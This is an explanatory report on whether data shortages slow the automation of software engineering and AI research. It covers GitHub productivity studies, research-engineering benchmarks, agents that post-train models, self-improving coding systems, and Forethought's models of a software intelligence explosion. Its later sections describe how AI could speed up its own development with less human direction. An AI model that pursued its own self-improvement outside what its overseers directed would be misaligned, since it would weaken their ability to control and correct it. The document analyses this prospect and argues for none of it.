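*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured how much of the extra code turns into finished software. It studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three generations of tools: tools that complete a line of code, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone.

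| Measure | Level compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Repositories worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, while releases rose by 30%. Counting releases can understate progress if each release contains more than before, but it still reflects what users receive more closely than counting lines of code.

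Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by treating software as a chain of stages, each of which combines the output of the previous stage with human work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means that extra AI output is a poor replacement for missing human work. If both inputs have equal weight, an assumption made here only for illustration, the output of a stage is

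Y = (0.5 × X^(−3) + 0.5 × H^(−3))^(−1/3)

X is the output of the previous stage and H is human work, both set to 1 at the start. Doubling X raises Y by 21%. However large X gets, Y rises by at most 26%, because people still have to review, combine and release that output.

This limit applies only while people do the later stages. If AI could review and release software as well as it writes code, H would grow along with X. Releases have risen only a little partly because AI can't yet do those stages, or because companies don't yet let it.

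There is less published evidence on deployment than on coding. *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Jaloza, 2026) describes how Microsoft replaced the software behind one of its AI assistants while the service was live, so AI companies are at least attempting difficult deployments. People were still in charge of this deployment, as they were when Sumner tried out the new Bun by hand before merging it.

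Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has risen sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, and more slowly in Google Play. But total use of new apps in their first three months has not increased in any of the marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined. The extra apps may be poor, or people may take time to find them. Demand is also limited, since a person with one doctor needs only one booking app, even if AI can easily write more. The study leaves out software that companies build for their own use, where demand could be greater.

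### Maintaining old programs

AI has helped much less with old code. At the company He and colleagues studied, adopting AI was associated with 44% more pull requests in repositories created since 2022, but only 12% more in older ones, a rise too small to distinguish from chance. The older repositories also used different technology, so age may not fully explain the difference.

Osmani (2026) suggests in *Brownfield Agentic Engineering* that an old system's repository no longer fully describes how the software behaves, because some of that knowledge is in people's heads, in other systems, or in what other teams have come to expect. For example, an agent could read every line of a clinic's booking site and find no sign that the billing department copies appointments from it every Friday. Unsupervised agents may then produce software that works but has the wrong design.

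Routine maintenance is easier to automate. *Rewriting All of Spotify's Code Base, All the Time* (Mitic and Kelly-Fenton, 2026) describes an agent called Honk that makes the same kind of change across thousands of repositories. Spotify had to deal with a bottleneck of pull requests and pushed its teams to set up their code in a standard way. Changing how a company works to suit the agent is an alternative to finding training data for every unusual setup.

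### Deciding what to build

The best broad test of less structured work is the *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. It gives agents 240 real freelance projects with the client's files, and people judge whether a client would accept the result as no worse than a professional's. The projects include game development, product design, architecture, data analysis and video animation, so most of them are not programming. At first, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

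This rise is evidence against the idea that AI can improve only where a computer can check the answers. But the best agent still failed on more than half of the projects, and the index leaves out the hardest part of many jobs, which is working out what the client needs. The clients had already written down what they wanted, and the index excludes work that requires talking to them along the way, so a high score would not show that an agent could discover the clinic's shared phones.

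*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The gap can widen even as AI improves at both, if it improves faster at tasks whose answers are easy to check. Kapoor and colleagues also expect the speed of AI's effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. Demirer and colleagues' results fit that view, although they can't distinguish the effect of slow organisations from that of AI doing some work badly.

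### Obstacles from 2025

Gu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering*, listed nine obstacles to automating the field. They thought at the time that translating large programs often required substantial human oversight, citing a year-long move from one version of the language Scala to the next. The obstacles appear below, with a rough estimate of how much of each remains.

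| Obstacle | What remains in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Using programming tools | Little: agents install software, run tests and save their own changes |
| Handling large amounts of code | Little, if good tests exist, as they did for Bun |
| Coping with new versions of libraries | Little for routine updates |
| Difficult algorithms and unfamiliar problems | Little in competition-style problems, more in unfamiliar work |
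| Rare languages and specialised libraries | Some: Claude could read Zig, but it was translating into a more widely used language |
| Planning long projects | Some: the best models complete about half of well-specified tasks that take a person a week |
| Understanding how a codebase works | Some, especially in old systems |
| Measuring performance | Much: design and maintainability still lack good automatic tests |
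| Working with people | Much: agents still depend on people to say what they want |

The obstacles where AI has made the most progress are mostly ones where an agent can quickly check whether it has succeeded. The data available in 2025 may not have been enough for this progress, because labs have since built hundreds of thousands of practice tasks. But developers were able to supply some of the missing data within a year or so, which weakens the claim that the shortage blocks automation altogether.

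### What would remove the remaining weaknesses

More training data would probably help most with talking to customers, where existing data covers too little of the work. But even a well-trained agent would need permission to phone the clinic's manager, which companies could grant today.

For work on old systems, access to a company's internal knowledge probably matters more than training. An agent that could read the team's past messages and ask the billing department questions would learn things no general dataset contains. Better algorithms would help it remember them. Erdil and colleagues expect that rich enough practice will eventually produce models that learn on the job from their own successes and failures, as people do. If that happens, AI developers will not need to collect data on every company's peculiarities in advance.

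Poor design is harder to fix because its consequences take so long to appear. Better data could link design choices to later repairs, and better algorithms could learn more from each case. Poor design also matters less when code can be rewritten quickly. Sumner observes that until very recently a project like Bun could not switch languages. If agents can replace half a million lines in 11 days, a team can recover from more mistakes in its code. It would still be hard to reverse a decision that other people's software depends on, or one that has already exposed patients' records.

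Rules about who may approve a release and a lack of customers for another app can slow the spread of AI even after it has the necessary skills. Neither data nor algorithms will remove these limits, so slow adoption alone is weak evidence of a data shortage.

In May 2025, Erdil and colleagues predicted that software engineering would be among both the first and the last white-collar jobs to be automated. They expected AI to write the vast majority of code soon, while engineers moved to defining what software should do, planning features, testing and coordinating teams. The prediction about code has largely come true at the most enthusiastic companies. Testing has turned out to be easier to automate than they implied, but people still do much of the planning and coordination.

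Full automation may not have to wait for an AI that can do nearly any computer work, though they suspect it will. A company could stop needing software engineers before then if people in other jobs could tell an agent what they wanted. The clinic's manager, for example, already knows that patients share phones and needs no software expertise to say so if the agent asks.

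## Data for automating AI research

Nobody knows yet which change will make an AI model better, so researchers have to find out by experiment, and they can run only some of the experiments they think of. They can't ask someone who already knows the answer, as a programmer could ask the clinic's manager what the booking site should do even when it isn't written down.

### What a researcher has to learn

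Suppose a lab's test suggests that its coding model starts building as soon as it gets a request, without asking the customer any questions. One researcher blames the training data, which contains few conversations with customers. Another blames the rewards, because asking questions never helped the model pass a test. A third thinks the model asks good questions but the lab's test fails to count them. Testing each theory requires a different experiment. The code for all three is ordinary programming, and public repositories contain plenty like it. The hard parts are choosing which experiment to run first and judging whether a two-point gain on a small model is real and would hold in a large one.

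Little of this judgement is public. *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) observes that published reports usually give the final recipe for training a model and leave out the research behind it. A paper on the lab's coding model would describe the experiment that worked and might not mention the other two. Even the lab's private records have a gap that ordinary software records don't, because nobody knows what the rejected experiments would have found.

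Examples of judgement about the largest training runs are even scarcer. Each run is so expensive that a company does only a few and keeps the details from competitors. Small runs are a partial substitute, but a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one.

### The research cycle step by step

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks the work of a leading AI company into more than 60 tasks, grouped into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. The table's entries are rough judgements. Its steps are similar to these phases, but it separates choosing the initial question from deciding what to do after a result.

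| Step | Data that exists | Who holds it | Can a computer check success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a question | Published papers, internal proposals and chats | Mostly the labs, and researchers' memories | No, the payoff may take months to appear |
| Design the experiment | Methods sections, internal plans | Public for small experiments, labs for large ones | Partly, by running it |
| Implement it | Research code, and code in general | Public, plus the labs' own code | Mostly, with tests and known results to reproduce |
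| Run it | Logs of training runs | Public for small runs, labs for large ones | Partly: a crash is obvious, a subtle bug is not |
| Interpret the result | Papers' conclusions, internal discussions | Both, but failures stay mostly private | Partly, by repeating or extending the experiment |
| Decide what to do next | Logs of researchers' working sessions | Labs | Only in hindsight |

AI is strongest in the middle of this cycle. In one benchmark, a model must rerun the code and data behind a published paper and confirm the results. Anthropic reports that models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and nearly always 15 months later. AI is weaker at design, at least when the design isn't scored automatically, as METR found when it had models design new AI tests.

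### Whether labs can make the missing data

Forethought concludes that a shortage of data might significantly delay the automation of AI research. That depends on how well skills learned through reinforcement learning transfer to other tasks. If they transfer poorly, a lab may have to build practice tasks for most parts of a large and varied job, or record its researchers' screens. If they transfer well, practice at debugging and running small experiments could also improve a model's choice of experiments, so the lab would need far less data.

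AI companies have an advantage because they can observe their own research and create data wherever a model does badly. Forethought suggests that models could produce good demonstrations by thinking for a long time, and could also write tests, scoring guides and practice environments. It is describing a later stage, when AI research is already speeding up, but companies have the same access to their own research today, along with human experts who can check the results.

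*AI development as the first fully-automated job*, a short forum post, argues that workers in other fields may stall when asked to help automate their jobs, while AI developers accept the risk and already automate whatever they can. The engineers who protested against Meta's recording programme are a counterexample, so willingness varies even inside AI companies.

Two projects show how to turn research into tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test built from 41 real bugs in its own research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. GPT-6 Astra solved 78% of them, clearly more than the previous model but below the level that OpenAI treats as a sign of high capability for self-improvement. Outsiders can work from published papers instead. For *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026), Gao, Yu and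 colleagues had agents search three years of conference papers and a public testing platform for datasets that could each become a model-training exercise. They found 547 candidates, got 315 working, and kept 281 that gave stable scores and separated strong models from weak ones.

Both projects cover work with a clear measure of success. A lab that recorded its own researchers would capture more of their judgement, but it would collect far more examples of small decisions than of large ones. Suppose 1,000 researchers each choose an experiment every working day and a new project every three months. In a year the lab would record about 250,000 choices of experiment, 4,000 choices of project and perhaps a handful of decisions about its largest training runs. The lab could also check a researcher's choice of a small experiment by running the rejected alternative, but it couldn't do this for a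 training run that takes up most of its hardware.

### From research engineering to training models

METR's *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues) was an early direct comparison of AI agents and human experts on the same seven research-engineering tasks, such as making a piece of GPU code faster. METR chose the goals and provided a way to measure progress. The 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts.

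With two hours in total, the best agents of the time, built on 2024 models, scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. The 32-hour result uses the best of several separate attempts, so it reflects both how well people use extra time and how much the best expert stood out. The agents submitted solutions more than ten times as fast as people, but most of their solutions were no better than the code they started from.

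Newer tests involve a larger piece of research. In PostTrainBench, an agent has to improve a small model that has only been pretrained by training it further. According to Epoch AI, the agent has one GPU and ten hours, with no starter code or human help. It finds its own data and methods, but the benchmark's designers choose which skill it has to improve. The benchmark covers four models and seven skills, for a total of 28 combinations.

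| Who did the further training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 7.5 |
| Best agent when the benchmark came out, March 2026 | 23.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 36.4 |
| The small models' own developers | 51.1 |

The March figure is from *PostTrainBench* (2026), and the rest are from Gao and colleagues' comparison. The scores are not strictly comparable. Gao and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and the DeepSeek model themselves, using a set of tools and instructions from *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) that had raised GPT-5.4's score from 23.2 to 26.9. In ten of its 28 runs, the DeepSeek model also had a larger model teach the small one. The rules allow this, but it takes less research skill than finding a good recipe.

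### Teaching a model to train models

Gao and colleagues then tested whether data could improve this skill. They had strong models attempt the exercises built from papers and recorded their sessions. They discarded those that showed bad habits, such as trying one recipe after another without looking at the trained model's mistakes, or that brought no measurable improvement. They turned the remaining 324 sessions into 1,240 training examples. Training a 35-billion-parameter model to imitate these examples raised its PostTrainBench score from 13.1 to 30.0, slightly above GPT-5.5's.

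That is a large gain from very little data, and the quality of the data mattered a lot. On a shorter version of the benchmark, the model scored 53 after training on sessions that passed both filters, compared with 31 using only the filter for bad habits and 26 using only the filter for results. A session can end well by luck, so its final score alone doesn't reliably show whether the research was worth copying.

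The examples also included few sessions on tasks where the teachers were weak. Many of the exercises involved difficult mathematics, but the teachers rarely improved a model at it, so the filters removed most of those sessions. On the shorter benchmark, the trained model then made no progress on competition mathematics. A frontier lab has this problem with everything its best model can't yet do, and it has no stronger model to copy.

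Gao and colleagues point out that although their model improves smaller models, nobody has used it to train its own successor.

### Four agents and 104 hours

Zhou and colleagues' experiment came closer to a full research project. Four copies of Claude Opus 5.5, each with eight GPUs, had to turn a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters into a good general assistant. People wrote the one-sentence goal, built the tests and provided starter code for common training methods, but gave no research advice. The agents could use public datasets, problems they generated, and the output of models they had trained.

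After 104 hours, the agents' model scored 67.3 on the six tasks they had been working on, against 66.5 for the developer's official version. On a second set of tasks, which the agents didn't know existed, it scored 48.2 against 47.9. These differences are too small to show which model is better overall. The agents' model was better at tasks that need several actions in a row and worse at logic and mathematics. The developer's reasoning models still beat it by a wide margin.

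Some of the work looked like real research. One agent noticed that its model got stuck repeating itself when it always chose the most probable next token, as most of the tests required. Reinforcement learning wasn't fixing this, because the model chose tokens partly at random in its practice attempts and so rarely got stuck. The agent removed the randomness from a quarter of the practice attempts and rebuilt its training problems, and its score rose from 49.7 to 57.3. The other agents soon copied the idea.

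But every main step in the final recipe was a known method, and the agents explored few alternatives. Within an hour, all four had settled on the same public dataset, which supplied 76% to 87% of the public data in their first training mixtures. They caught problems with its format and difficulty but rarely checked whether its answers were correct. Much of the available public data was made with stronger models, so the agents also depended on earlier research they could not have done with the model they were given.

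The campaign's costs help explain why research is harder to practise than bug fixing. The total was about $11,800, and the agents' thinking accounted for only 9% of it. The agents spent 87% of the time waiting for jobs to finish. They requested 255 full evaluations, so each one cost about $46, including the training that led up to it. A lab that wanted a million such results to learn from would pay $46 million with a model this small, and more than $4 billion with a model 100 times as large trained on the same amount of data.

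### Systems that improve their own software

Some systems improve the software around a model instead of training one. The newsletter Turing Post recommends asking what any such system improves and which decisions people leave to it.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses Gemini models to improve programs. The models propose changes to the code, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. Engineers chose the goal and wrote the test. Apart from what Gemini had learned in training, the only data the system needed was the scores. AlphaEvolve found a faster way to split up large matrix multiplications, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. That saving matters at Google's scale but is small as self-improvement, since halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of 1%.

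The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, rewrites the program that turns a language model into a coding agent, including its tools and workflow. It tests each new version on programming problems and keeps an archive of versions to build on. Its score on a sample of SWE-bench, the family of GitHub repair tasks, rose from 20% to 50%. The only new data came from the test problems, which the researchers chose. The underlying model stayed the same, so the agent improved by making better use of the model's existing abilities. The researchers also set the procedure for choosing which version to change next, and the system could not alter it. A later system, Hyperagents, can also rewrite its procedure for improvement, according to Gao and colleagues, but it too works on the agent's code.

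Progress on well-measured goals like these can be very fast. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it speed up the code that trains a small AI model. The average speedup rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. Anthropic warns against reading this as a real-world training speedup, because the result depends on how inefficient the starting code was. OpenAI runs a similar test on one GPU and notes that doing well on it doesn't show that a model can design and run full-scale pretraining.

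### Measuring research judgement

Anthropic has also tried to measure how well models choose what to do next. It took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken an unproductive direction, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A copy of Claude that could see how the session ended then compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026.

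These were moments when the researcher was known to have chosen badly. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. If a tenth of a researcher's choices were bad and the rest were strong, a model with these success rates would make the better suggestion about 24% of the time. It could still be useful as a second opinion, but replacing the researcher with it would make the research worse. The trend is harder to dismiss, although Claude both made the suggestions and judged them.

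The same method could produce training data. A lab could search its logs for turning points, use what happened later to label choices as good or bad, and train a model on the labeled choices. The labels would reflect what worked within a session, so they would be more useful for teaching a model to find the cause of a crash than to choose next year's project.

In another Anthropic project, agents tried to find ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the stronger model did only as well as the weaker one, and 100% meant it did as well as when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and how to score it. The result also didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

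### What AI companies report about themselves

Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines merged into its production code, counting only lines it can trace to Claude. The company's leaders have given figures of 90% or more, but those figures include experimental code and short scripts. The 80% figure may be an underestimate, since the tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines come from other automatic tools.

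By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. The company considers this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI let them produce about four times as much. Anthropic thinks this estimate was also somewhat too high, and cites METR research showing that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

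OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning an AI that people can give clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person in its research organisation. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Running time is only a rough measure of that work, as the long waits in Zhou and colleagues' experiment suggest.

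OpenAI also sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's six phases. Output in every phase had grown since January, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. Measuring by tokens exaggerates the gap between planning and the other phases, because a decision to stop a project takes one sentence and the code for an experiment may take thousands of lines. The record of interventions is more informative. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at researchers' tasks, and counted only tasks with a clear outcome. Of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half had needed a person to step in at least once.

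### How far this is from research without people

People at OpenAI still set research priorities, choose which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Anthropic argues that AI could greatly speed up research even if people kept choosing the goals, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If setting the direction took 5% of researchers' time and AI did the rest, each researcher could direct 20 times as much work. The lab would need enough computing power to run the experiments, and Anthropic's staff already have far more ideas than the company can pursue. Limited computing power makes it more valuable to choose the right experiments, which is the skill AI has the least data to learn from.

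Zhou and colleagues' agents worked without research advice for just over four days, and their progress slowed well before the end. Their best score reached about 60 after $2,400, and the last six points cost roughly another $8,000. A person could have changed the goal, questioned the tests or dropped the project, but the agents were allowed only to raise the score. To learn when to make such decisions, a model would need records of projects that people abandoned or redirected, and some evidence of whether those decisions were right.

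## Whether self-improvement would run short of data

Suppose an AI learned to do all of a lab's research, including choosing what to try next. Once it invented better methods than people had used, it would have no human examples of them to learn from. That could stop it from improving further, or only slow it down.

### When progress speeds up

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) imagine that AI takes over all research on AI software while the number of chips stays the same. "Software" here means everything except hardware, including training data. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, which then improve the software further. But the easiest improvements come first, so each one takes more work than the last.

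Eth and Davidson use a simple model to show how these two effects compete. One AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18, four AIs need four and a half months, so progress slows. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, two AIs finish in a month and a half. If every later doubling also takes three-quarters as long as the one before, progress becomes infinite after eight months. In reality, physical limits would eventually slow it.

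Eth and Davidson summarise the balance as r, the number of times software doubles whenever the total amount of research ever done doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, which means that doubling the research effort more than doubles the efficiency of the software. The time each doubling takes, as a multiple of the one before, is

2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last. If r is 0.7, each takes 35% longer than the last, but progress could still be fast for a while. For example, if the first doubling took a month, software would improve about 30-fold in the first year.

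Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast efficiency grew with how fast research effort grew. For image recognition, Epoch AI's central estimate was 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its estimates for other fields ran from 0.8 for chess programs to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson think these figures miss some kinds of improvement, so their best guess for AI software is between 1 and 4. But Epoch AI's figures all come from years when researchers were also getting more computing power.

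### Whether it would need more data

Developers have trained each generation of models on more data than the last. If progress depended on this growth, a self-improving AI would soon run out of data. Forethought replies that forecasts of a software intelligence explosion extrapolate gains in efficiency, which means getting the same ability from less computing power and less data. Researchers need to run more experiments over time, but they can reuse the same data in each one.

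Fixed hardware also limits how much data a lab could use. To train on twice as many tokens, the lab would have to halve the size of the model or train for twice as long. Practice tasks are a partial exception, because a model stops learning from a task once it always passes. But the lab then needs harder tasks rather than more tasks of the same difficulty.

Efficiency is improving quickly, though estimates differ widely. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain at about sixfold a year, which means the computing power needed for a given ability halves every 4.6 months. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, estimates 16-fold to 60-fold a year. It tracks the models that reach each level of ability with the least computing power, and some of those come from developers who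 can copy the leaders' methods or train on their models' output. An AI that was already the best in the world couldn't do this. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* warns that the data behind the whole debate is less reliable than most people realise.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in models' abilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Smaller training runs need less code, so Anthropic has been making rapid progress without the larger runs that a shortage of code would hurt most.

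### OpenAI's pretraining record

If developers were running out of text, the effect should have appeared first in pretraining. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code that it had kept out of training.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the record for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the typical probability its newest model gave the correct token grew by about 2% a year before February and 17% a year afterwards. Under a standard scaling law, loss should instead fall more slowly as it approaches its floor.

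gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests a simpler explanation for the change than AI having begun to speed up its own development. A backlog of human research, combined with computing power that OpenAI had not yet used, could produce the same curve. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

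There are also doubts about the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that Toby Ord suspects the result is an artefact, and that OpenAI acknowledges the sample of code is small. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but unlikely. A model trained on more code like OpenAI's would also do better on this test without improving as much at other things.

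Loss is an incomplete measure of ability because it leaves out reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the later model was far more capable. According to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but o3 scored 149 on an index of capabilities and GPT-4o scored 127. The reverse may be happening now. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on a Swedish technology site, reports that capability indices show no jump to match the one in loss. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens as they work.

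Similar caution applies to Anthropic's models, whose scores on Epoch AI's capability index began to rise about twice as fast in late 2025. In a 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models had a similar speed-up when the company introduced reasoning models in 2024, at a time when agents were still too weak to help much with research. Anthropic's speed-up may have come from adopting reasoning models later.

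OpenAI's record is good evidence that a shortage of text has not ended progress in pretraining, but it doesn't show that progress no longer depends on better data. Loss can fall because a lab used more computing power, better algorithms or better text, and the loss curve looks the same in each case.

### Better data counted as better algorithms

"Algorithmic progress" usually means the improvement left over after accounting for computing power. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the term a bit of a misnomer, because the improvement can come from better data as well as better algorithms.

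The essay *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that algorithmic progress comes mostly from better data. Alibaba's Qwen3 models have almost the same design as Meta's much older Llama 2 but perform far better. The essay attributes this to Qwen3's training data, which is larger and full of generated mathematics, code and questions that resemble the tests. Labs have also spent heavily on data from experts. Two of the largest suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion, most of it apparently from AI labs. The essay reports no experiment but proposes training old and new model designs on both old and new data to see which change helps more.

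*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an article on Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports an experiment of this kind. The researchers trained small models using combinations of publicly available model designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The table shows how much less computing power the 2025 versions needed to match the 2019 ones. The last row is calculated from the article's yearly figure of 1.57 for both changes together.

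| What changed | 2019 version | 2025 version | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model design and training method | GPT-2 | OLMo-2 | 3.7 times |
| Training data | OpenWebText | UltraFineWeb | 12.0 times |
| Both | | | about 15 times |

Data mattered more, although the two gains overlap. If they were fully independent, they would multiply to about 44.

This result matters for self-improvement because most of the newer datasets are better selections from the same archive of web pages, and better selection from a fixed archive eventually stops producing gains. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the two gains combined. If all progress had the same mixture and progress from data stopped, r would fall by two-thirds. An r of 2.4 would become 0.8, and progress would slow down instead of accelerating into a software intelligence explosion.

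That is a worst case, and the experiment gives only weak support for it. The largest training runs used 10¹⁹ operations, less than a millionth of the number used to train a leading model. The researchers think careful selection matters more for small models, which have little room to store useless information. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a study in which filtering improved results at small compute budgets but worsened them at large ones. The experiment also left out reinforcement learning, generated data and new data from experts, which have driven much of the recent progress.

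Ryan Greenblatt, whom the researchers consulted, thinks data progress could speed up. An automated researcher could test many of the kinds of changes that improved datasets in the past simply by training a model on each version and comparing the results. An AI could run far more of these comparisons than people do if it had enough computing power.

### Beyond the best human examples

Even an AI that was excellent at choosing data might have trouble once people had no better data to provide. Forethought uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the best data that developers can easily get from people or from things people have built. A recording of a top researcher designing an experiment is close to this ceiling, while a recording of a student doing so would be well below it. A practice task in which a model rebuilds a complicated program is also close to the ceiling.

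Most improvements in data quality so far have moved data towards this ceiling. Developers filtered out bad web pages, then replaced casual labellers with experts. To go further, an AI has to make data that is better than anything it has seen. One way is for a model to think about a problem for a long time. Developers then train a new model to reach the same answer quickly, and the new model can think for a long time about harder problems, and so on. This is the idea behind "iterated distillation and amplification". Another way is to build tasks whose answers are easier to check than to find.

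These methods already work in some areas. AlphaZero learned from games that were better than any a person had played. Claude's 52-fold speedup of a small training program shows that models can now do some work on AI software that is better than most experts could demonstrate. Forethought says that data in many areas has been approaching the human ceiling for some time. If progress in those areas hasn't slowed, the ceiling probably matters little there. The rapid growth in METR's time horizons suggests that progress hasn't slowed for software tasks with good tests.

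Choosing research projects is harder because no quick test can show which choice is better. A model that spends a day thinking about which project to pursue may only write a more persuasive case for the wrong one, and a new model trained on that answer will make the same mistake faster. Thinking for longer produces better data only when the model can recognise a better answer or an experiment can show which answer is better.

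### Techniques without a literature

The other problem is that the data may not cover everything the AIs need to learn. Forethought expects a software intelligence explosion to begin around when a company would progress as fast with only its AIs as with only its human researchers. Those AIs would be much faster, more numerous and more knowledgeable than people, but they would probably still need far more examples to learn something new. They would match human researchers partly because people had written so much about the methods used in the research.

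If an AI invented a replacement for the Transformer, a new programming language or a new way to organise research, nobody would have written anything about it. The AI might understand its own invention poorly, since finding a technique is easier than understanding it deeply. Forethought compares this to general relativity, which physicists understand far better now than Einstein did in 1917. An AI could therefore equal human researchers on the methods it inherited but fall behind them on the ones it invented. Forethought calls this the "paradigm tax".

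The obvious solution is for the AI to write about its invention and train the next model on the result. It would have to write far more than a few papers, because a model with today's sample efficiency needs to see a technique used in many different situations. But at the price of $15 per million tokens that Erdil and colleagues used, a million articles of 1,000 tokens each would cost $15,000, which a large lab could easily afford.

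Making those articles correct would cost much more. People wrote about the Transformer after using it, so their advice reflects what went wrong. An AI would have to try its new technique in many settings to learn the same things. Zhou and colleagues' agents spent $46 per evaluation. At that rate, 100,000 small experiments would cost $4.6 million, and experiments on large models would cost far more. Forethought also notes that training on generated text alone often works less well than training on a mix that includes human writing.

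A lab could avoid this problem by sticking to familiar techniques, but then it would miss the best new ones. Either way, progress would be slower than past trends suggest.

Some evidence suggests that a model can learn a new skill from fewer examples than this argument implies. Gao and colleagues used just 1,240 examples to more than double a model's score at training other models. But the model had already learned most of the methods in those examples during pretraining, so they mainly taught it how to go about the work. A better test would use a technique invented after the model's training ended. Researchers could compare how many examples the model needs to use that technique well with how many it needs for a similar one covered in its training data, and repeat the test on each new generation. If the difference shrank, the paradigm tax would be falling.

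### Learning from fewer examples

The tax would disappear if AI learned as efficiently as people, who can often start using a new technique after reading one paper and trying it a few times. Forethought thinks an AI could reach this level by the end of a software intelligence explosion, and describes four routes:

- better training algorithms, with the human brain as proof that learning from little data is possible
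- better "in-context learning", in which a model picks something up from material in front of it without any change to its parameters
- generated data that gets more out of each real example
- a new approach to AI, which many AI researchers could search for at the same time

In-context learning may be the most promising route, because models already need far fewer examples for it than they do in training. There is less evidence of progress in making training more sample-efficient. Forethought is unsure how much language models have improved in this respect, and Patel sees little sign that they have. But Eth and Davidson cite an analysis of reinforcement learning on Atari games in which the practice needed to reach a given score halved every 10 to 18 months.

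A learning method that an AI developed on coding problems might fail on other work. Forethought replies that learning methods carry over to new subjects much better than trained models do. A model that has learned chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning method worked for both. Researchers designed the Transformer for text, but it also works for images, audio and robots. A lab could check this before relying on it, for example by developing a method on code and mathematics, then trying it on the game World of Warcraft, accounting software and old government computer systems.

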